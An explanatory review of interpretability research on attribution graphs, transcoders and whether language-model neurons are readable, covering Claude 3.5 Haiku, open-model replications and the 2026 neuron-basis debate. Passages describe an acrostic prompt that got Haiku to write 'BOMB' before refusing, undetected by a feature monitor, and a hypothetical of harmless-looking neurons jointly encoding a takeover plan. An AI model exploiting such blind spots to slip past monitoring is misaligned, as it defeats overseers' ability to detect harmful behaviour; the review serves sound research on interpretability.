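The choice of groups leaves a lot of room for judgement. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. But a different analyst might have chosen different groups from the start.

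### From Dallas to Austin

In Haiku's graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the "capital" group promotes "say a capital", which promotes "say Austin". On another route, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which also promotes "say Austin". Together, the two routes amount to the reasoning a person would use. The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "say Austin".

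The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions in Haiku itself. When they inhibited the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, while "say a capital" stayed about the same. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. This selectivity is better evidence for the graph than the change in the answer alone. If the "Dallas" features had been important to the model in general, inhibiting them should have disturbed "say a capital" as well.

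The "California" features that changed the answer to "Sacramento" came from the graph for the Oakland prompt. That graph had the same structure, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". The researchers made similar swaps with other places, and had to intervene more strongly when the new features did not represent a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into this circuit.

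The California swap left the "Dallas" features alone, so the shortcut should still have favoured "Austin", yet the model said "Sacramento". The route through the state can therefore outweigh the shortcut, at least at the strengths the researchers used. But Ameisen and colleagues say they often had to set the added features well above their typical activity in experiments like this. So we can't tell from the swap how much of the original preference for "Austin" came from the step through Texas and how much from the shortcut.

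### How well the graphs predict interventions

In the usual intervention, researchers change a feature's strength and calculate once how this affects the MLP outputs over a range of layers. They then hold those outputs fixed and run the original model from the end of the range. They also keep the attention patterns fixed at their original values.

Ameisen and colleagues note that such an experiment is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because the graph and the intervention use the same reading and writing vectors. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising a token's score. Inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically, so the researcher needs to check whether C and the token's score fall too. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, which do not depend on the CLT's vectors in this way.

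To check the graphs more systematically, the team ablated each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The graphs are therefore a useful guide to which features affect which others, but with many exceptions.

The local replacement model did worse on a more demanding test, in which the researchers made the same disturbance in it and in the original model and compared the responses. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies compounded over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, which counts against the hope that a bigger map will be more faithful.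 The researchers suspect that freezing the normalisation causes part of the error in size.

A graph can identify the right features without showing exactly how they work. To add 36 and 59, Haiku combines a route that estimates the size of the result with one that works out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself to get the 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The graph had correctly identified features that control the last digit, but the obvious explanation of what they do didn't predict the second result.

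The experiments in these case studies are also fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often set them to negative values, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graphs make much more detailed predictions than these experiments can test.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a figure that matters more than these correlations to someone who wants a particular answer explained. They present it as a rough impression, and the published examples all come from the successes. Even in those cases, they say, the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

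### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head determines how much weight to give each earlier token and what information to copy from those tokens. Researchers call the first part the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit, after the matrices involved. An attribution graph with frozen attention covers only the OV circuit.

For some prompts, this removes the interesting part of the computation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph attributes the answer to the earlier "Sally", which is correct but not very helpful, because it doesn't explain why the model copied that word and not another. The problem is more serious with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku chooses option B, 1945, and the graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show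 how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. Before softmax turns them into weights, a head's attention scores have a simple form. Let x_q be the residual stream at the token that receives information, x_k the stream at an earlier token, and W a matrix that belongs to the head. The score for that earlier token is

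score = x_q · W x_k

If a sparse autoencoder rewrites both vectors as sums of features, one can multiply out the product. Each pair of features, i at the receiving token and j at the earlier one, contributes

s_i × s_j × (d_i · W d_j)

to the score, where s is a feature's strength and d its direction. The remainder consists of terms that involve constants and reconstruction errors. With 200 active features at each token there would be 40,000 pairs for a single head, so the researchers list them by size and read from the top.

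Kamath and colleagues also had to find out which attention heads carried each edge. This is impractical with transcoders, because the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans just one layer. But this makes the steps through the MLP layers nonlinear, and transcoders had been used to keep those steps linear. An edge through an MLP may therefore describe how the features interact on one prompt but not on others.

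The researchers used this method to explain more of the "Aunt Sally" case. The heads that copied "Sally" favoured names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the input to the attention scores, the model suggested generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on 3–10% of the heads at once, probably because other heads compensate when one stops working.

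For the multiple-choice question, the researchers found attention heads that gave more weight to an option if its text had activated a "correct answer" feature, and they confirmed the mechanism by moving that feature from one option to another. This is real progress, but it doesn't explain what activated the "correct answer" feature on 1945. The graph pointed to features for the end of the war, but beyond those, error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

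When Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, they found that one set of attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched and another set responded when they didn't. Turning down a "yellow" feature and turning up a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They saw similar behaviour when the model checked whether 18 + 5 is 23. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question, which is probably how someone without the trace would have explained the answer.

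The method explains attention scores, but this does not fully explain attention. Softmax sets each token's weight relative to the other tokens' scores, so a head may give weight to one token mainly because the others scored low. Researchers can look up those other scores, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

### What others have reproduced

Tracing a model requires access to its activations, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude, but they can try the method on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library, circuit-tracer, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed in the company's fellowship programme. Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research, lets anyone make and edit graphs in a browser. The first release supported Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, both much smaller than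 commercial chatbots.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later published a joint account of their replications. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report there that Gemma 2 2B also gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas, and that it has a shortcut that skips Texas as well. They again found that CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders, though the per-layer ones were "not dramatically worse". By the time they published, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

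One of their experiments shows that a closer copy of a model does not necessarily give a better explanation. They trained a set of transcoders further to bring the replacement model's output closer to the original's. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the two outputs, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, which means slightly more of the influence in the graphs came from error nodes.

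The joint account also describes a problem with inferring a general method from a single graph. Earlier research found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but transcoder graphs of the same task show many features that each handle a few combinations of digits. The transcoders may have broken up a continuous structure. A graph can still be a useful record of one calculation, such as 57 + 39, without showing how the model adds in general.

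Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran the closest thing to a test against a known answer. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues partly worked out how GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, of which 79 were active at a typical token. The CLT matched the model's top token 59% of the time, in line with Anthropic's results.

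The graph contained features that promote larger numbers, and finding them didn't require the laborious experiments of the earlier study. But several of them worked differently from the known neurons. One of the most influential promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was exactly 11. A third promoted smaller numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt and suggests that combining many prompts might have given a cleaner circuit. That may well be right, but someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer usually has only one prompt.

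### Developments in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability posts from January to early July 2026, as listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, include HeadVis, a tool for examining attention heads, and a method for translating a model's internal state into ordinary language, but no new version of circuit tracing. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report in a short preliminary note in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering it will change the model's behaviour. This could help researchers choose which features to test.

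Other groups have been extending the method. Neuronpedia (2026) now offers graphs that include attention, using tools from the research group OpenMOSS, so work on the gap that Kamath and colleagues addressed is no longer confined to Anthropic's models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training CLTs and producing graphs from them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both images and text, though human experts still had to work out the final circuit from each graph.

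These projects use small models partly because training a CLT takes so much computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a high-end AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, they estimated 3,844 hours, about 18 times as long.

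## The view that the model's own neurons are readable enough

An analyst who could read a model's neurons directly would not have to train transcoders or sparse autoencoders, and would avoid their errors. By 2023 much of the field had given up on this idea, partly because of an OpenAI project that tried it.

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model OpenAI released in 2019. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated it, along with its activation at every token, and wrote a short label. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the label alone. Each label's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

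The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had labels that captured more than half of the variance, which requires a correlation of about 0.7. Anthropic's results with a small one-layer model in the same year were no better. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

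But a score may be low because the neuron responds to unrelated things, because GPT-4 missed the pattern, or because the label is right about the subject but too vague to predict how active the neuron will be at each token. The 2023 results therefore left open the possibility that the neurons were readable but the tools for reading them were poor.

### Tracing an answer through neurons

A neuron could be a useful unit for tracing even if nobody has a good label for it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Their main task was grammatical agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the logit difference between the two verbs measures the strength of that preference. They used 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons that mattered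 for each type of sentence, and another 40 to test the result.

Arora and colleagues made two changes to earlier practice. The first was to use each neuron's own activation. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had used the output of an MLP layer, which adds together the contributions of all its neurons, so each entry of the output mixes thousands of them. Switching to individual activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Some of the evidence against neurons had therefore come from studying layer outputs rather than individual neurons.

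The second change was a better estimate of each neuron's effect. Researchers often use integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between two versions of a prompt. That took ten backward passes through the model in this experiment, and the results can be noisy. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which takes one backward pass through a linear copy of the model. The copy freezes the same quantities as an attribution graph does, and also the part of each neuron's function that makes it bend. The score for a neuron v is then

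attribution of v = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

Here x is the original sentence, x′ is the same sentence with the subject's number changed, and m is the logit difference. The last factor, which comes from the linear copy, gives the change in m for a small change in v. A neuron that is equally active on "The parents" and "The parent" gets a score of zero, however active it is.

Gated neurons need one more rule because they multiply two numbers. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 2, so the activation is 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient would credit each with 6, for a total of 12. To make the credit add up correctly from one layer to the next, RelP halves the gradient at this step, so each number gets 3 and the total remains 6.

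The highest-scoring neurons form the circuit. Arora and colleagues then tested it on the original model, where they set every other neuron to its average activation:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula m(M) is the logit difference in the intact model, m(C) the difference when only the circuit still works normally, and m(∅) the difference when no neuron does. If these are 4, 3.8 and 0.5, faithfulness is 3.3 / 3.5, or about 0.94. They also ran the reverse test, in which they ablated the circuit and left everything else alone. They call the result completeness, and a good circuit scores close to 0. (Ameisen and colleagues use the same word for the share of a node's input that their features explain, where a high value is good.)

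About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. The model has some 459,000 neurons, and the experiment counted the same neuron at two different tokens as two. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features needed about as many units for the same result, which removes a main reason for training a sparse autoencoder, at least for subject-verb agreement.

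Agreement is an easy case, however, because it comes up constantly, the choice is between two words, and the circuit is an average over hundreds of similar sentences. The circuit also included only MLP neurons, so the attention layers kept running as usual outside it. Arora and colleagues therefore also tested the chat version of the same model on a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for separate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the answer by steering them. So the two-step route that Lindsey and colleagues traced with transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also visible in the neurons of at least one other model.

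### Transcoder features that match single neurons

If neurons give circuits as small as learned features do, it isn't obvious what the features add. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They could compare the two directly because neurons and transcoder features each have a direction they read from and a direction they write to. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, but when strongly active it behaves roughly as if it had one, equal to their sum for its positive pole and their difference for its negative pole.

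They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same neuron. For some comparisons they use 0.6. This is a demanding test, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity near 0. But it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so a feature that only just passes is similar to the neuron but not a copy of it. In most of the transcoders the neuron features form a separate cluster, which makes the cut-off less arbitrary, although the gap between that cluster and the other features lies anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9.

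In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1% for the 27-billion-parameter model. They accounted for much more of the activity, 57.9% and 82.8% respectively, because on average they were active more than ten times as often as other features. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models, neuron features' share of the activity was near zero in the first layers and passed 50% only around the middle of the network.

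Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders more than once from different random starting points, to see which features would turn up again. The last two columns here follow from their counts by subtraction and division:

| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 7,600 (94%) | 2,200 (about 9%) |
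| 256,000 | 14,200 | 12,600 (89%) | 7,800 (about 3%) |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 10,500 (91%) | 11,500 (about 1%) |

They conclude that only neuron features have a stable counterpart in the model. The counts mostly support this. Nearly all neuron features recur and hardly any of the others do, although in the largest transcoder about half of the features that recur are not neuron features. This is a concern for anyone who wants to explain an answer with an attribution graph. If a graph contains a feature that a second training run would not have produced, the feature may be one of many possible descriptions of the computation. The description could still be good, because two dictionaries can divide up the same activity differently and both predict it well, but it is harder to claim that the feature is part of the model.

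They also compared the two kinds of unit as replacements for the original MLP layers. They kept only the most active neurons at each token, typically about 50 per layer, and added a small linear correction. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders, even though it reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately. Much of what a transcoder learns may therefore improve the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. However, the pruned neurons did badly without the correction, so this version of the neuron approach still needs an extra trained component.

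Transcoder features were still clearly better than neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best feature and the best neuron and looked at the text on which each was most active. The feature was active on the right phrase for 75.6% of the phrases, and the neuron for almost none. Neurons did better, at 20.1%, in a mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 model, presumably because it has so many more of them. Such a model passes each token through a few of many small MLP blocks. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they were most active, but clearly harder over the rest of their range. The copies are mostly of late neurons, so we can learn little from this result about the early steps of an answer, where problems with transcoder traces also often arise.

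### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

Arora and colleagues knew in advance which behaviour they were looking for. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons without deciding beforehand what the groups should do. They ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the predicted token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the network of links into groups of at most 128 neurons, which they call communities.

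They tested every community on new prompts with three interventions at the last token. Removing the community had to change the model's predictions a lot. Removing all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except a few that matter to a large share of prompts, had to leave the predictions nearly unchanged. They also checked that removing every MLP neuron in those layers substantially harmed the predictions, because otherwise the second test would be too easy to pass.

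One community consists of six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". When the researchers removed these six, the median KL divergence from the original predictions was 4.99. When they kept the six and removed nearly all of the other 86,000 neurons in those layers, it was 0.053.

This is about as clean as evidence for a neuron circuit gets, but it also shows how little such a circuit may explain. Llama continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential". Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial". The neurons therefore explain why Llama produced "essential" rather than "crucial", but not why it produced "essential" rather than "important" or "integral", which also start with a vowel. Something else in the model evidently determined the meaning of the next word, which is what most people would ask about.

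The six neurons can also compensate for one another. One of them produces most of the group's effect on its own, yet removing any one of the six, including that one, hardly changed anything. Other communities depend more on individual neurons. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Thousands of communities passed the tests on some prompts. Together they explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. A single community explained twelve or more layers for only 3.3% of prompts. According to labels assigned by a language model, the communities mostly reflect frequent and rather mechanical habits, completing common phrases or holding back particular words, and only 3.7% have to do with looking up or computing something. Shilov and colleagues point out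 that their method can miss groups, partly because it covers only the last token, so 10.3% is not an upper limit.

WASD, a method from March 2026, starts from the output instead and looks for conditions on neurons that are sufficient to produce it. Such conditions are close to what people usually mean by a reason. But there can be more than one sufficient set. Shilov and colleagues found that more than one pair of the six neurons behind "an" kept the predictions nearly the same, so an explanation that names one pair leaves out the others.

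### Cammarata's argument about superposition

Cammarata helped persuade the field that neurons were unreadable. He is now at Goodfire, and on 15 October 2026 he published an essay arguing the opposite, which he calls a working hypothesis. He thinks researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are the right parts to study.

The best-known piece of that evidence is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, Cammarata describes looking again at the familiar grid of images and asking what one thing they might have in common. He decided that the neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes push its activation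 the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it and the face of a dobermann does not. These other images matter because people can always think up a description that covers two things they have already seen, and covering pool tables as well is a small test that this description passes.

Cammarata's general explanation is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then comes to respond to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata thought he had finally found a real mixture in a frontier model, where a neuron was active on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded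 the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words.

His most systematic evidence also comes from InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained new versions of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to mix unrelated concepts, the small versions should have mixed them the most.

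This is evidence against superposition as an explanation for unreadable neurons in that model, but language models still have some superposition. The 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B all write to a residual stream with 4,096 entries, so their writing vectors have to overlap, even if each neuron has one clear meaning.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

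### Why 1.7% and 90% are not like for like

Many readers compared the 90% with the 1.7% of 2023. As Mowshowitz also notes, the two figures measure different things.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | A whole neuron | One pole of a neuron |
| Basis | All 307,200 neurons | Preliminary audits |
| Requirement | The label predicts more than half of the variance in activations | The pole has one main job, and related offshoots are allowed |

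The 2023 test's requirement that a label predict how strongly a neuron activates probably matters most. A neuron with a clear job could fail because its label didn't predict whether its activation at a given word would be 2 or 8. The neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" might also fail if GPT-4's label mentioned only the letters. Both neurons could count as readable under the newer standard.

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. With that sample size, chance alone could shift the figure by about four percentage points. Since the model is the same as in 2023, most of the gap between 1.7% and 90% must come from better tools and a different standard, but it isn't clear from either figure how much is due to each.

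Cammarata doesn't hold firmly to the exact number, which he says in a footnote depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations are counted. For example, a Donald Trump neuron is weakly active on MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a Titanic neuron on other voyages and steam engines. When he examined some sets more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small. He had at one point removed the overall score from the essay, then put a rough number back because early reviewers felt lost without one.

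### The dispute over the labels

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. If related offshoots count as part of a neuron's main job, whether a neuron passes depends on how good the rater is at finding relations, and people can find a connection between almost any two things. Researchers could check for this by showing raters a mix of passages from two different neurons and counting how often they still find one main job.

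Cammarata answers in part that the number of meanings a neuron has matters less than why they share it. He would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with grouped meanings, presumably grouped because the network handles them in similar ways. This may well be right about how networks learn, but explaining one answer requires knowing which of the grouped meanings was involved, and the neuron's label doesn't identify it.

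A 2023 study by Jing Huang, Christopher Potts and others had already found errors in labels written by language models. Some labels were wrong about which texts activate the neuron, and others were wrong about its effect on the model. Shilov and colleagues cite this study and treat the labels for their own communities with caution for this reason.

Cammarata's essay announced a companion paper with more detail on very large models such as Kimi K3. That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, appeared on 10 November 2026, but its experiments use Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller mixture-of-experts model. It does test the labels, which AI agents wrote, in several ways.

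In one test, a language model used a neuron's label to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. But the test was rather lenient because the comparison was with random text. A label like "American politics" would probably do well for the Trump neuron, because few random passages are about politics. That label still wouldn't explain why a model mentioned Trump rather than another president.

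A second test is harder to pass with a vague label. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that a language model had predicted from the neuron's label. This undid 73% of the damage they considered recoverable. The result applies to strong activations, where they found neurons have most of their influence. They also concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", a more modest position than the essay's title suggests.

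Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it, and their result is more useful for explaining a single answer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds the same thing in both cases, and its existing automatic label didn't mention "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. If this holds up, a neuron with several meanings is less of a problem than it seems, because it will usually contribute only one of them in any one answer.

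Labels like these also have some practical value. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by their labels and by what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### What a correct label for every neuron would add

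Suppose someone had a correct label for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, at every level of activation, and wanted to know why the model completed the Dallas prompt with "Austin". They would have one important advantage over someone using a feature dictionary, because a full list of neurons covers everything the MLP layers compute, while even the largest dictionaries miss many concepts.

The list would be long, however. Tigges and colleagues found that they could remove the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model's selected expert blocks and raise its prediction error by only 2.9%. That leaves 320 active neurons per layer at each token, or 12,800 in a model with forty layers. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the measurement on 23 open models and reports that the list gets longer as models get larger. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons, compared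 with 37.9% for the smallest, but that is still about twenty times as many neurons for each token. Even if neurons in larger models have narrower and clearer meanings, as Cammarata argues, an analyst would have far more of them to read.

Most of those neurons have little to do with any particular choice between two words, as the 200 neurons for agreement show. Finding the ones that matter takes attribution and ablation, and the neuron labels don't help with this. The labels also don't cover the attention layers, which carry the information about Dallas to the end of the prompt.

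Identifying the right neurons may still not give a reason that a person would recognise. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. An explanation of the answer "Austin" might then consist of eighty neurons for Texas, government, southern cities and similar concepts, each with a small effect. The labels would all be accurate, but the analyst would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that neurons which look harmless individually could do something quite different in combination.

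## The view that a partial map can mislead about single answers

Someone can accept that most labels on a map are correct and still distrust the explanations people build from them. One reason is Neel Nanda's worry about combinations of neurons. Another is that the unmapped part of the model may have determined the answer. Experiments don't always catch such mistakes, because models can partly make up for a component that a researcher removes.

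### Correct labels and joint effects

Suppose unit A is active when a question mentions aspirin and unit B is active when the patient is a child. A later neuron makes the model warn against a treatment, and its activation is

c = max(0, a + b − 1)

where a and b are the activations of A and B.

| Question | a | b | Warning neuron c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin for an adult | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paracetamol for a child | 0 | 1 | 0 |
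| Aspirin for a child | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both labels are correct, but neither includes danger. An analyst who tested A on questions about adults would find no effect on warnings. It is also hard to divide credit for the warning between A and B. On the last question, removing either one lowers the neuron's output from 1 to 0, so their separate effects add up to 2 even though the output is only 1.

This case is easy because any doctor could guess what the two units do together. In Nanda's version, as Hindustan Times paraphrases it, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. The example is absurd, presumably on purpose, since nobody who read those two labels would think to check the pair. Checking every pair is also impractical, because the 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs, and a joint effect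 may involve many more than two neurons.

Anthropic's tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku includes a real case of this kind. A user asked the model to combine the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. The model wrote "BOMB" and began to answer before it refused. In the attribution graph, features for the separate letters each raised the score of "BOMB", and the researchers found no sign that the model had represented the concept of a bomb before writing the word. A monitor for a "bomb" feature would have detected nothing until the model had written the word.

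The best reply is that if A and B jointly affect the answer, either a later unit receives both signals or both add to the same output score. In the aspirin example, the warning neuron's reading vector would show that it draws on A and B. An analyst can therefore check the receiving units, of which there are at most hundreds of thousands, instead of every pair. For a single prompt there are even fewer to check, and an attribution graph already shows which active units feed into which.

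In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit with the same structure. This is a good reason not to assume that every pattern across neurons carries a hidden meaning.

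It doesn't remove the problem, though, because a joint effect can also be spread over many receiving units, none of which stands out. The letters of "BOMB" were combined only at the output. Cammarata's own account of neurons makes combinations more important, if anything. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he says a neuron often acts like a gate, letting some of the incoming signal through and keeping some out. A gate's effect on a given prompt depends on the signal it receives, and a label that lists the texts on which the neuron is active doesn't include that. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage of the dispute, reports that he regards the importance of combinations as an open question.

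### When the unnamed part decides the answer

Direct contributions to a logit difference add up, so an analyst can sum those of the named features and subtract the result from the total to find the unnamed part. For example, a hypothetical model answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an insurer should pay a claim, and three named features are active. The numbers below are invented contributions to ℓ(Yes) − ℓ(No).

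| | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Complete documents" | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| "Long-standing customer" | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| "Reported late" | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Total of named features | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Unnamed part | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Logit difference | +2.0 | +0.5 |

On the first claim, the named features favour the answer the model gave but account for only a quarter of the margin. By themselves they would make "Yes" about 1.6 times as likely as "No", whereas it is actually about 7.4 times as likely. An explanation based on them would therefore be right about which answer they favour but leave out most of the reason the model gave it.

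According to the second claim, the named features alone would have produced "No", and the model said "Yes" because of the unnamed part. An analyst who lists the named features that favoured "Yes" can still explain the answer by saying that the documents were complete and the customer was long-standing. Both statements are true and both features pushed towards "Yes", but the explanation is wrong about what decided the answer.

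The unnamed remainder can also mislead, because large opposing contributions can cancel out. A remainder of +0.9 might be the sum of +3.0 from a sign of hardship and −2.1 from a sign of fraud. A remainder close to zero is therefore weak evidence that the map has found everything important.

The usual scores for attribution graphs can't distinguish between these situations because they don't account for whether the error nodes contributed positively or negatively to the answer. Someone explaining a single answer would also need the signed totals.

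*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the more telling measurements of how large the remainder is in practice. OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activations. Although they replaced the activations at only one place in the model, its ability to predict text fell to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

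Researchers sometimes call the part of a network that a map misses dark matter. Hyperdimensional quotes Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, as saying that a large fraction of what is in a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark studied it in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), mainly using autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. For every token, they took the error vector e = x − x̂, the real activation minus its reconstruction, and measured how much of e a linear function of x could predict. If an autoencoder's dictionary merely lacks some features, and those features are linear directions, such a function should predict the errors fairly well, because the missing features are still present in x.

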